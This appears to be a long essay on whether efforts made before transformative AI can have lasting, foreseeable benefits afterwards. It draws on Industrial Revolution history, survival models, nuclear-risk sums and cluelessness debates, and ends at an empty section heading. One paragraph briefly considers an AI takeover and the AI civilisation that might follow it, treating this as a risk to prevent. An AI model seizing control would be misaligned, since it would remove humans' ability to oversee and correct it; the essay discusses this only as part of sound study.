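# Can work done before transformative AI have predictable good effects afterwards? The evidence from the Industrial Revolution

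## What is being asked, and why does it matter?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some people who expect TAI within their working lives conclude that it will change the world so thoroughly that nothing done beforehand will matter afterwards, except work that affects how the change itself goes. On that view, a campaign to reform parliaments or prevent wars can do good only until TAI arrives. We can check this view against the Industrial Revolution, which is over and is one of the changes used to define TAI. People were working for democracy and against slavery before it had run its course, so historians can investigate what became of their efforts.

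### What counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). Comparing AI's effects with past revolutions leaves much to judgment, so he added a more detailed test. An AI system would probably qualify if it could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives a transition as large as those revolutions. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages. An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could also qualify by becoming the main driver of such a transition itself. A machine could meet this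 test while lacking many human abilities, so the term is broader than "artificial general intelligence", a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can, or "superintelligence", an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every field.

*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some people use the term more loosely, for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Such changes are too small for this report's question, since few people would think electrification wiped out the effects of everything done before it. Open Philanthropy found that most people who came across its definition imagined too small a change, so it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution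 or the two world wars. In *AMA* (2021), an open question-and-answer session, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, mentioned a numerical cut-off from her own forecasting work. The cut-off, which she called arbitrary, was growth of 30% a year, at which an economy doubles in under three years.

### The Industrial Revolution in outline

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, and historians usually date it from 1760 to 1830. *The Industrial Revolution* (2018), Merchants and Mechanics' summary of work by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, calls these dates somewhat arbitrary because a 1760 start excludes Newcomen's steam engine and Kay's flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving. New techniques spread through cotton textiles, iron and steel, mechanical power, shipping, railways and agriculture. Clark's *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*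 (2002) credits these techniques together with more than doubling the economy's productivity. In *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, Komlos (2003) argues that the Industrial Revolution changed the very basis of human existence. The Malthusian trap is the older condition in which population grew whenever output did, so living standards soon fell back to their earlier level.

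Historians disagree about how fast this happened. The essay *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* describes the gradualist position, whose leading proponents include the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. On this view, the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the factory arrived gradually in a few small sectors, with no sudden leap in the eighteenth century. Mokyr's *Editor's Introduction* reports that a growing number of historians would drop the term "Industrial Revolution" as "a concept too many", though Mokyr himself treats it as a useful abstraction. It is also unclear whether the Industrial Revolution broke with the longer history of economic growth. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) made a very crude check by comparing the size of the world economy with the time it took to double. The Industrial Revolution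 fell almost exactly on the earlier trend, but the research group has no considered view on the question.

The dating of the Industrial Revolution affects which actions count as coming before it. A reformer active in Britain in the 1790s was working in the middle of the transition by the usual dating, but close to its beginning if the gradualists are right. Open Philanthropy notes in a footnote that the eventual impact of industrialisation may have been "essentially guaranteed by 1810", although most of it had yet to happen. An action can therefore come after a transition has become unavoidable but before nearly all of the changes that might erase its effects. Such cases are still evidence about whether effects last, but they are weaker evidence about whether people can predict them, because someone who can already see factories going up knows more about the coming world than someone who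 cannot.

### Aird's question

On 2 February 2021 the researcher Michael Aird asked Cotra a question in her session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. He wanted to know whether some work done before TAI has positive expected value for the world after TAI, other than through its effects on the world before TAI or on how the transition plays out. If so, he asked how much, and what sort of work.

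Aird's example was a world in which someone develops TAI in 2050 and the transition is more or less done by 2060. Suppose that people now improve the way institutions make decisions. A better-run government might avoid a war in 2045, which would be a benefit before the transition. It might also handle the arrival of TAI in the 2050s more wisely and so leave a safer world behind, which would be a benefit through how the transition goes. Aird was asking whether the work would also have a carry-over effect, meaning that governments would make better decisions from 2060 onwards because of it, over and above anything it did for the transition.

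A little notation makes the distinction exact. Let W be the value of the world after the transition, which depends both on whether someone took the action and on how the transition went. Write T₁ for the way the transition goes if they act and T₀ for the way it goes if they do not. The whole effect of the action on the later world then splits into two parts:

W(act, T₁) − W(no act, T₀) = [W(act, T₁) − W(act, T₀)] + [W(act, T₀) − W(no act, T₀)]

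The left-hand bracket is the effect through the transition. The right-hand bracket is the carry-over effect, which is the difference the action makes when the transition goes exactly as it would have without the action. Aird asks whether someone deciding whether to act could reasonably give the carry-over effect an expected value above zero. Even a tiny positive value would be enough for a yes, which is why he also asked to what extent.

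If "how the transition goes" covers everything that happens between 2050 and 2060, including which constitutions and treaties survive, then no carry-over effect is possible and the sceptic is right by definition. Aird meant only how people develop and deploy TAI. On that reading, reforms made in 2030 could affect the transition by helping a legislature regulate AI well in 2052, and could also have a carry-over effect by helping the same legislature respond competently to a famine in 2080.

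Aird suspected that some people in effective altruism were assuming the answer was no. They might think that nobody can predict effects on a world that has changed so much, or that the effects would be unimportant because, after the upheaval, the world would be, in expectation, as it would have been without them. He objected that neither belief follows from the definition of transformative AI. Countries, religions, ideologies, political systems and technologies that existed before the Industrial Revolution lasted for decades or centuries after it. People who pushed for democracy or the abolition of slavery also seemed to him to have had effects on the industrial world that were "probably predictably positive in advance".

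The survival of a religion or a country is weak evidence that anyone's efforts made a lasting difference. It shows that a vast economic change need not erase everything that came before, but the religion might have survived no matter who worked for it. The campaigners are much more relevant. However, Aird offered them as an impression, without historical work behind it, and it could be wrong in several ways. For instance, slavery might have ended anyway, in which case the abolitionists' lasting effect was only to end it some years sooner. TAI is also defined to include changes *greater* than the Industrial Revolution. If earlier work survived industrialisation, then a change of that size does not have to erase it, but a larger or faster one still might.

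### "Most compelling" and "only"

Cotra answered the same day, warning that she had not thought about it very deeply. Her first intuition was that the most compelling reason to expect a predictable impact lasting more than several hundred years is the possibility of lock-in, by which she meant technology that passes on values and preferences far more stably than anything available now. She imagined space probes carrying instructions for creating the kinds of digital life that people would morally value, with error correction to stop the instructions from drifting. She explained the attitude Aird had noticed by suggesting that TAI would probably speed up research into such technology enormously, so people may expect lock-in soon after TAI and act as if nothing else could affect the world after that.

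Aird replied on 3 February that this basically matched his own views, but he complained that people exaggerate such a view as it spreads. He wrote that they treat the "most compelling reason" as the "only reason", and a substantial chance that lock-in comes soon after TAI as a near guarantee. He said they also overlook the possibility of influencing a lock-in some time after the transition by means other than the transition itself, such as shaping political systems in long-lasting ways. He thought that a few leading thinkers might have considered the question and reached a conclusion, and that others had then picked up a simplified version without noticing there was a question.

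Cotra and Aird were also talking about different spans of time, which makes their disagreement look bigger than it is. Cotra's remark concerned effects that last longer than several hundred years. Aird's example begins in 2060, and an improvement in government that faded out by 2160 would still count as a yes to his question. The Industrial Revolution was about two centuries ago, so it provides some evidence about effects on Aird's scale and very little about those on Cotra's. How much the shorter span matters depends on one's ethics. Many people in these discussions are longtermists, who hold that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now. To them, a century of better government may look small beside a permanent lock-in, though it would still be a large benefit.

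### The nuclear-risk sum

Will Aldred put figures on the consequences of the assumption that Aird was questioning. In 2022 he coordinated the nuclear-risk programme of a summer research fellowship at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (*CERI SRF '22 nuclear risk stream*). One of his fellows asked him to elaborate on a claim that shorter AI timelines make direct work on nuclear risk less important, and he replied with a short calculation. If the risk of nuclear conflict is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one conflict in *n* years is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The risk of nuclear conflict before transformative AI (TAI) is then 22% if TAI is 50 years away, and 7% if it is 15 years away. Aldred concluded that TAI makes everything else less important, because every other hazard has less time to occur.

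Aldred acknowledged that the calculation assumes "a different ball game" after TAI, since otherwise there is no particular reason to stop counting when TAI arrives. He thought this assumption fair.

If nuclear weapons instead go on posing the same 0.5% risk a year after TAI as before, the risk over the next 50 years is 22% whenever TAI arrives. If it arrives in year 15, 7 percentage points of that risk come before TAI and 15 after, and Aldred's method leaves out the 15. But present-day work against nuclear risk won't necessarily help with those 15 points, because arsenals might outlast the transition while treaties and hotlines set up in the 2020s do not. For the work to reduce the risk after TAI, the improvement it makes has to last, which is a carry-over effect.

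To see how much can hang on this, imagine a programme that lowers the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.4% at once and, if it survives the transition, keeps it there for 50 years. The same formula then gives:

| Years until TAI | Risk before TAI at 0.5% a year | Reduction achieved before TAI | Share of the 50-year reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 4.0 points | all |
| 15 | 7% | 1.4 points | about a third |
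| 4 | 2% | 0.4 points | about a tenth |

Only the 22% and the 7% are Aldred's figures, and the programme is invented. But in general, when the timeline is shorter, a larger share of the possible benefit falls after TAI, so the value of such work depends more on whether its effects persist after TAI.

Aldred's compounding also treats each year's risk as independent of every other year's, as he noted. The forum post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* explains that this overstates risk over long periods, because nobody knows the true yearly rate and each year without a war is some evidence that the rate is lower than feared. In one of its examples, simple compounding gives a 76% chance of nuclear war within 100 years, while a model that lowers the estimated rate after each peaceful year gives 57%. A similar correction would lower Aldred's 22% by proportionally more than his 7%, which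 would narrow the gap between long and short timelines but not close it.

Aird agreed with nearly everything Aldred said, but questioned whether the premise was fair. He thought it at least 50% likely that the "different ball game" assumption is at least roughly true, but not 99% likely that it is almost entirely true, and he wanted people to consider the remaining chance when choosing causes and strategies. These bounds are loose, and he didn't explain how he reached them. Still, even a modest chance that the assumption is wrong can matter. If TAI is 15 years away and the invented programme has a 20% chance of surviving the transition, its expected benefit rises from 1.4 points to about 1.9, or by more than a third. That could change its rank among projects with similar expected benefits.

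### Why short timelines make the question pressing

In 2021 Cotra's median date for TAI was 2055, meaning she thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant in her session, had a median of about 2032. She agreed with him that the difference between 2050 and 2032 was "a big deal". She thought it would change Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that many people, especially those early in their careers, should change their plans substantially because of it.

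Expectations in this circle have since moved towards the early dates. The forum post *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a combination of several forecasts with a median of 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045. Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, says she sees a meaningful chance that the next 23 years will bring as much change as the last 10,000. A date of 2030 is roughly four years from late 2026, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

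Few efforts to reform a civil service, strengthen a court or negotiate a treaty pay off within four years. Someone who accepts both the early date and the "different ball game" assumption should therefore leave such work, or redirect it towards the institutions that will handle TAI's arrival. Someone who accepts the early date but doubts the assumption has a reason to stay, if the work is the kind that lasts. That doubt can also affect where they choose to work. Aird remarked that campaigners for democracy and abolition would have gained a great deal from knowing when, where and how industrialisation would come, because they could have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful.

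He still thought that longtermists should put more of their resources into influencing lock-in events before or around the TAI transition than into influencing later events by other means, but he found it "pretty plausible" that some should go elsewhere. Aldred later wrote that if humanity avoids extinction, more important changes of direction lie ahead after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and that people should plan for them now. Those plans would themselves have to survive the transition.

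## What would make an effect last through a transition and be foreseeable?

A plan made before the transition can fail in several ways. The upheaval may undo its results, other people may have been about to produce the same results anyway, or the results may last for centuries but turn out to be harmful. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought by the philosopher William MacAskill about the very distant future, sets out conditions that guard against all of these failures. With one relaxation, the conditions also fit Aird's question.

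### MacAskill's three conditions

MacAskill was answering people who think that, apart from preventing extinction, nobody can predictably improve the distant future, because the effects of our actions eventually wash out. His answer requires effects that meet three conditions. They must be path-dependent, meaning they could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently. They must be extremely persistent, meaning we should expect them to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, supposing that lifetime is long. They must also have a predictable influence on expected value, meaning they should change how good we expect even the very distant future to be.

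Path dependence and persistence are different, though easy to confuse. Writing has lasted for about five thousand years, but several societies invented it independently, so no single inventor is responsible for the world being literate. By contrast, a few thousand votes may decide an ordinary election, but the next government may reverse most of its effects.

A carry-over effect needs path dependence and predictability, but not *extreme* persistence. It only has to outlast the transition by long enough to do some good, as a court reform that lapsed in 2160 would. The shorter span also makes prediction easier, because the reformers only have to judge whether fairer trials will do good over a century rather than a million years.

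MacAskill concedes that civilisation has been in constant flux, and that this might suggest almost nothing has had the lasting effects he is looking for. He replies that the flux need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves wildly but still settles in one slot. People have not been able to control the future for long because they die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. He thinks advanced AI could remove these limits, for instance through institutions that AI systems enforce. If he is right, whatever survives the transition could last far longer than anything has before, but that leaves open how likely a reform from the 2020s is to survive it.

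### A model of survival

Suppose someone brings about a reform today and a transition arrives in T years. Until then, events end the difference the reform makes at a yearly rate h. The difference has a chance σ of surviving the transition itself, and afterwards events end it at a yearly rate k.

With a constant rate h, the chance that the difference is still there after t years is e^(−ht). The expected number of years of effect before the transition is the area under that curve from now until T:

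years before = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

To do anything afterwards, the difference must first reach the transition, which has probability e^(−hT), and then survive it. A survivor lasts 1/k years on average. So:

years after = e^(−hT) · σ / k

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of anything. The rate h is 1% a year throughout.

| Years to transition (T) | Chance of surviving it (σ) | Yearly rate afterwards (k) | Years before | Years after | Share after |
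|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 9.5 | 9.0 | 49% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 9.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 9.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 90 | 90% |
| 50 | 10% | 1% | 39.3 | 6.1 | 13% |

In the top row the transition destroys 90% of effects, yet about half of the expected value still comes after it. The reform has only ten years to work before the transition, but a reform that survives lasts another hundred years on average, so a 10% chance of surviving adds an expected ten years. If the transition destroys 99% of effects, the share of value that comes after it falls to 9%. When timelines are short, "almost everything gets swept away" is therefore too vague a claim to settle Aird's question, because it matters whether "almost everything" means 90% or 99%.

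A tenfold increase in k reduces the value after the transition by the same amount as a tenfold fall in σ. If AI permanently speeds up social change, a reform might survive the arrival of TAI intact and then disappear within a decade. MacAskill's argument about AI and persistence suggests instead that k is very small, as in the row where nine-tenths of the value comes after the transition. His argument concerns the world after the transition, so someone can accept it and still think σ is tiny.

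The idea of a constant yearly rate comes from Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), who wanted to know whether projects aimed at the far future can compete with ordinary charity. He imagines an action that puts the world into a better state, and "nullifying events" that arrive at a yearly rate r, after which it no longer matters whether anyone took the action. In the simpler of his two models humanity never leaves the solar system, and the value of the project is

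p · v · ∫ e^(−rt) dt

where p is the change the project makes to the probability of the better state and v is how much better that state is per year. The answer is extremely sensitive to r. On Tarsney's most cautious assumptions, $1 million spent against extinction beats $1 million spent on public health only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. On more generous assumptions about p and v, any rate below about 0.6% a year will do. His figures also show that at a rate of 1% a year, 99% of the value arrives within 461 years. The illustrations above are therefore about effects on Aird's timescale, and have little to do with Cotra's space probes.

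Tarsney's model does not include a transition. It starts a thousand years from now, and he defends the constant rate partly by arguing that the present period of unusual danger will plausibly have subsided by then. Anyone who applies the formula to the next fifty years has to add the transition separately. Using σ for this is crude because it treats survival as all or nothing, while a real reform might survive in a weakened form.

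#### Two ways for a difference to end

Tarsney requires that the better state last once it exists, and that the worse state last if nobody intervenes. The second condition, which he calls "complement persistence", is easy to forget when thinking about historical reforms. For example, a country might ban a cruel practice in 1800 and never repeal the ban, but industrialisation would have ended the practice by 1850 anyway by making it unprofitable. The ban would then make no difference after 1850.

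The rates h and k must therefore include both kinds of ending. If each year there is a 0.5% chance that a government repeals the reform and a 0.5% chance that the reform would by then have arrived without the reformers, the difference they made has about a 1% chance of ending each year. The same is true of σ, because a transition can cancel earlier work by destroying it or by producing the same result everywhere.

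Tarsney suspects that this counts against institutional reform in particular. He thinks that changes in institutions or values are relatively easy to undo, or to achieve later if the first attempt fails, compared with preventing extinction. This judgment is plausible, though not based on measurement, and it concerns the kind of work Aird had in mind.

#### Not knowing the rate

Uncertainty about k raises the expected duration. If k is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a year, a surviving effect lasts either 1,000 years or 10 years on average, so its expected duration is 505 years. Using the average rate of 5.05% instead would give only 20 years. Tarsney makes the same point about r: the longer an effect has already lasted, the more likely r was low all along.

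Tiny probabilities can add a lot to an expected duration. If a reform has one chance in 10,000 of lasting a million years, that chance alone adds 100 years. Tarsney worries that the case for longtermism may rest on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and he is unsure whether we should trust expected values in such cases. A yes to Aird's question that depended on the one chance in 10,000 would satisfy only the wording of the question. The illustration with two equally likely rates avoids this problem because each rate has a probability of one half.

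### Contingency and sign

So far we have assumed that the reformers caused the reform and that the reform is good. To drop the first assumption, we multiply by contingency, c, the chance that the reform would not have happened at about the same time without them. If another group was as likely as not to have won the same vote that year, c is 50%. We leave later catching-up out of c because h, k and σ already include it.

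The other assumption needs a factor for sign. Let q be the chance that a surviving effect is good, and suppose for simplicity that good and bad effects are equally large. Good effects then contribute q and bad effects take away 1 − q, which leaves 2q − 1. The expected carry-over effect, in years of benefit, becomes:

carry-over effect = c · (2q − 1) · e^(−hT) · σ / k

At q = 100% the full value remains. At 60% only a fifth remains, and at 50% none does, however long the effect lasts. If bad effects are twice as large as good ones, q must exceed two-thirds for the expected value to be positive.

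People can usually judge the near future better than the far future, so q should be higher before the transition than after it. Suppose c is 50% in the top row of the table, and q is 90% before the transition and 60% after it. The value before the transition then falls from 9.5 years to 3.8, and the value after it falls from 9.0 years to 0.9. The share of value that comes after the transition drops from about half to about a fifth. With these numbers, doubt about the sign reduces the value after the transition more than doubt about contingency does.

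The factor q describes effects that *survive*, but an institution can survive and become harmful. A tariff on grain may protect most people's livelihoods in a farming country, and then raise the price of their bread once most of them work in factories. Tarsney raises a similar worry about whole civilisations, which may shift between good and bad institutions and values. Ensuring that a civilisation exists would then have an expected value of about zero, even if it lasted. He finds it hard to believe that the good and the bad would balance so exactly, but he thinks the possibility deserves investigation.

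### Fading and cancelling

When MacAskill's opponents say that effects "wash out", they mean that the effects fade until the world is, in expectation, as it would have been without the action. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad calls something close to this "rapid diminution" and uses "washing out" for cases in which possible good and bad effects cancel. Here "washing out" means fading, and Thorstad's sense is called "cancellation". The model represents fading with h, σ and k, and cancellation with 2q − 1.

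Thorstad defines rapid diminution as the case where the probabilities of large effects shrink faster than the effects grow, so that large effects add little to the expected value. For example, if the long-run effect of an action follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives saved, the chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is below one in a million.

Thorstad thinks most actions are like this, because it is hard to find past events with large and lasting effects, even where one would expect them. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Decades after the American bombing of Vietnam, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. He adds that the atomic bombs had other long-term effects, since they ended a war. The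 recovery of a city is also a rather special case, because people had strong reasons to move back to a good harbour, and nobody has a comparable reason to restore a repealed law. The bombings do show that the size of an event is a poor guide to how long its effects last.

Thorstad illustrates cancellation with a drive down the road, in which the driver might crash into the person who would otherwise have founded a world government, or into her chief opponent. He also mentions the Roman sack of Carthage, which surely changed the course of Western civilisation, though even now it is very difficult to say whether for good or ill. He gives two general reasons to expect a lot of cancellation. First, many Bayesians think that if we begin with no idea of an action's long-run value, we should treat good and bad outcomes symmetrically, and weak evidence then moves us only a little from symmetry. Second,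 forecasts of long-run value are poor evidence. Researchers have checked only a few sets of forecasts over 20 to 30 years, with mixed results, and Thorstad knows of no such studies over centuries outside narrow scientific fields. Value is also harder to forecast than a single quantity such as malaria deaths, because it depends on many things, such as health, population size and freedom.

A formula that Thorstad adapts from the economists Gabaix and Laibson shows how much difference a bad forecast should make. Start with a prior centred on zero, with variance V, and suppose that a forecast puts the value of some action at s, with an error of variance N. The best estimate is then

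s · V / (V + N)

If the error variance is nine times the prior variance, a forecast of +100 should become an estimate of +10. More noise would shrink the estimate further, but never to zero, and would never change its sign. This limits how far Thorstad's argument counts against Aird. Thorstad disputes the claim that long-term effects usually outweigh short-term ones, and for that it is enough to show that the expected long-term effects are small. Aird asked whether the expected carry-over effect is above zero, and then how far above, and noise affects only the second answer.

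### Cluelessness

The formula needs a prior and an error variance, just as the survival model needs a value for q. Philosophers who write about cluelessness doubt that we have any sound way of getting such numbers. The debate goes back to James Lenman's 2000 argument against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his premises. Many actions affect which people come to exist, and many trivial actions lead to ones that do. Suppose a man stops to give a stranger directions, so she gets home a few minutes later, and she and her husband conceive a different child. That child's descendants marry, vote and fight, and within a few centuries the population is different. The consequences that anyone could foresee are tiny compared with the rest. Lenman concluded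 that consequentialism cannot guide us.

#### Simple and complex cases

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, replies that cases like the stranger's are harmless. For every story in which the delay leads to the birth of a tyrant, there is another in which the lack of a delay does. We have no reason to favour either story, so we can give them equal probability and let them cancel. She calls this "simple" cluelessness. Todd (2021), in *Cluelessness*, answers a popular version of the worry in much the same way. A child whose life you save might become the next Hitler, but the chance is minute, and the child might equally become the next Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose wheat varieties helped to prevent famines.

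Greaves thinks "complex" cluelessness is more serious. In these cases, we have reasons to expect particular good effects and particular bad ones, but no idea how to weigh them. For example, a reformer in the 1790s might have wanted to make the state better at raising taxes. A more efficient state might build schools and sewers, but it might also conscript larger armies and conquer more colonies. These effects arise through separate mechanisms, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes. The dispute changes little for political reforms, because they are hard cases on either view.

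We can represent this predicament with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Maximal Cluelessness* (Andreas Mogensen, 2021) considers someone whose evidence supports such a range, and who regards an option as permissible unless an alternative is better on every probability in it. Suppose we can say only that q will lie between 45% and 60% after the transition. Then 2q − 1 lies between −10% and +20%, and the carry-over effect in the earlier illustration lies between −0.45 and +0.9 years. Someone with that range could not reasonably say that the effect's expected value is above zero, so the answer to Aird would be no.

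The reform might still be worth doing, because its effects before the transition were worth 3.8 years, which puts the total between about 3.4 and 4.7. But if surviving effects last ten times as long, with k at 0.1%, the carry-over effect ranges from −4.5 to +9 and the total from −0.7 to +12.9. It is then unclear whether to attempt the reform at all, purely because its effects might last, so persistence helps only if we have some idea whether the lasting effects will be good or bad.

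Imprecise probabilities are controversial, but rejecting them would not solve the problem. *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell 2019) sketches a formal treatment without them and argues that the standard tools of decision theory still cannot handle the situation.

#### Replies

Some replies to Lenman defend consequentialism without showing that we can predict consequences any better. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that our ignorance of consequences is no worse for consequentialism than scepticism about knowledge is for the belief in a real world. The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which has the same title as Lenman's paper, distinguishes what matters from whether we can reliably track it. Both could be right and we might still have no idea whether a given reform will do good in 2100. Giving up consequentialism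 would not help much either. Greaves points out in lecture slides that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight and so faces the same problem.

Burch-Brown's reply to Lenman in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) is more useful here. Burch-Brown argues on statistical grounds that Lenman is too pessimistic, because we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we cannot trace the consequences of any single act. If that holds for reforms, q could be above 50% for a *class* of reforms, such as those that give people legal protection against violence, even if nobody could trace a particular statute's effects over the next two centuries. Whether it does hold over such periods is partly a historical question.

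MacAskill's Forethought essay provides material for a further reply to the people Aird was criticising. They believe that work on how the transition goes is worth doing, and much of that work aims to stop AI systems from taking over. MacAskill points out that an AI takeover would probably be followed by a growing civilisation of AIs. To think the takeover bad in the long run, one must judge that this civilisation would be worse than one under human control. Anyone who trusts that judgment has already given up the blanket claim that we cannot compare post-transition worlds. They can still say that the sign of an AI takeover is much easier to judge than the sign of a court reform a century on. That seems fair, but it is a claim about two values of q, and the value for court reform still needs an argument.

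#### Unawareness

All of this assumes that we can list the possible outcomes. A reformer in the 1790s could not have assigned a probability to nuclear war, because the idea did not exist. Tarsney mentions our inability to conceive of fundamentally new ideas and technologies among the problems his model leaves out. In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni developed this difficulty at length as a challenge to anyone who tries to do good impartially. The outcomes we have not thought of may matter more than the ones we have, and he argues that we cannot assume they cancel out.

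I do not think this has a conclusive answer in the abstract, but unawareness is worse for some actions than for others.

It matters most where the value of an effect depends on details of the later world, as with the grain tariff. People can have some reason to think that those living in a later century will be better off if they are not enslaved, even without foreseeing factories or nuclear weapons. The consequences that reformers of the 1790s could not imagine have now had two centuries to appear, so we can partly check whether they overturned what the reformers expected.

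### Hindsight and foresight

Aird asked about effects that people could have predicted, so even a clear case of earlier work doing lasting good would answer only half of his question. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of humanity but could not have known it. He calls that person's time "pivotal" but not "influential", because he defines influence as the expected good that someone can do with the knowledge they have.

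Tarsney draws the same distinction, between a lack of control and a lack of knowledge. He imagines someone with only ordinary human powers who knows the objective chances of every outcome of every action. That person could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a good path, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade powerful people to follow it. Tarsney infers that if we cannot improve the far future, the reason is ignorance. By the same argument, somebody in 1750 could almost certainly have done things that would have made the industrial world much better. This helps Aird only if somebody in 1750 could have identified those things. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has challenged people to say what even someone who foresaw industrialisation in 1780 could usefully have done.

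Hindsight also misleads us, because we remember the campaigns that worked. Suppose that of a hundred campaigns that look equally promising at the start, ninety fade, six do lasting good and four do lasting harm, as in the earlier illustration with σ at 10% and q at 60%. A historian who studies only the six will conclude that lasting good is easy to foresee. A well-informed observer at the start would have given each campaign a 6% chance of lasting good and a 4% chance of lasting harm. If the good and the harm were equally large, the expected carry-over effect was still positive. So an effect can be predictable, in the sense that matters here, even if it will probably never happen, and a campaign that failed may have been a good bet.

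Some actions pass the test of foresight fairly easily. Thorstad accepts that the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects funded by the US Congress, may have passed it. Since the 1990s, the survey has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, for about $70 million. Astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, human survival can last a long time, and the only question of value is whether it is good for humanity to continue. Few political reforms have all of these advantages. The survey is a weaker example of a carry-over effect, however, because its catalogue would survive the transition but make little difference afterwards, since a world with TAI could presumably compile a new one quickly.

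The American founders are a harder case. MacAskill suggests that they enabled liberal values to last, in a modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years by writing them into the Constitution. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into the order that follows, he thinks the founders will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have preferred. They meant the Constitution to outlive them, and they had reasons to think that limits on government would still be worth having in a later age. But they could not have known that thirteen farming states would become a leading industrial power and later a leading developer of AI, so much of the influence their values gained that way was luck from their point of view.

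## What could someone in the 1700s have foreseen about industrialisation?

The American founders had to act without knowing what their country would become. The reformer in Ben Garfinkel's challenge has part of that difficulty removed, because they know that industrialisation is coming, but Garfinkel still doubts that this knowledge would help.

### Importance without leverage

Garfinkel raised the challenge in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 conference talk to effective altruists, some of whom were changing careers to work on AI. Garfinkel reconstructs an intuitively appealing argument for such a change. Its premises are that effects on future generations matter most, that technology is likely to make the future very different from the present, and that AI stands out among the technologies likely to do so. Its conclusion is that working on AI gives people a great deal of leverage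 over the future.

Garfinkel largely accepts the premises but denies that the conclusion follows. He uses "leverage" to mean finding something that could go one way or the other and is then likely to stick in a foreseeably good or bad way, which is close to MacAskill's three conditions. A technology can transform the world without giving anyone such an opportunity. It is very hard to say what the first people to work with steel, the wheel or the steam engine could have done to make the world foreseeably and lastingly better. Garfinkel's main example is an Englishman in 1780 who wants "this industry thing" to go well, with results that still matter today. Garfinkel isn't sure the man could have done all that much.

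In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel moved the date back to 1750 and imagined a reformer who knows that industrialisation will be very important and wants to improve the world of 2000. Pressed for ideas, he suggested influencing which country industrialised first, helping the technology to spread faster, or speeding up economic growth. He had doubts about all of these. One was about persistence, since England became extremely dominant by industrialising first but its position had faded two hundred years later. The other was about contingency, since the institutions that produced the outcome were so hard to change that perhaps no individual or even large organisation could have altered it.

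He also thinks that people can be too early. An ancient Greek who noticed that some fish give electric shocks could have done nothing useful about nineteenth-century electrification. Garfinkel and Lempel discussed a possible exception, the scientists who met in the 1970s to agree on ethical rules for genetic engineering before it had any large effects. Lempel's impression was that some of these rules have survived, but that parts are out of date and don't cover experiments that many people now consider dangerous.

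The forecaster Peter Wildeford has similarly asked what someone living in 1720 could have done to make the industrialisation of 1760 to 1820 beneficial instead of harmful. One person replied that people at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Garfinkel worked, had chatted about the question, but that nobody seemed to have studied it seriously.

How much someone could have foreseen depends on the date. In 1720 Newcomen's engines were already pumping water out of mines, but there were no cotton mills. By 1780 Richard Arkwright's water-powered mills were spreading and James Watt's improved steam engine was on sale. Garfinkel's Englishman could have visited a working factory in Derbyshire, whereas Wildeford's would have had to imagine one.

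Garfinkel's challenge bears less directly on Aird's question than it seems to, because it is about making industrialisation go well, and Aird set aside effects that come from changing how the transition goes. If Garfinkel is right that people in 1780 could not have done this, that is mainly a problem for those who think work done before a transition matters *only* through its effect on the transition. An opponent of slavery in 1780 needed abolition to last through industrialisation, and some reason to think it would still be good afterwards, but did not need to influence how industrialisation went. Garfinkel also asks for results that last until 2000 or later, while Aird would accept several decades.

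Garfinkel assumes that his reformer of 1750 knows industrialisation is coming. To judge whether anyone could have known this, we can look at the predictions of people who tried to foresee it.

### What people expected

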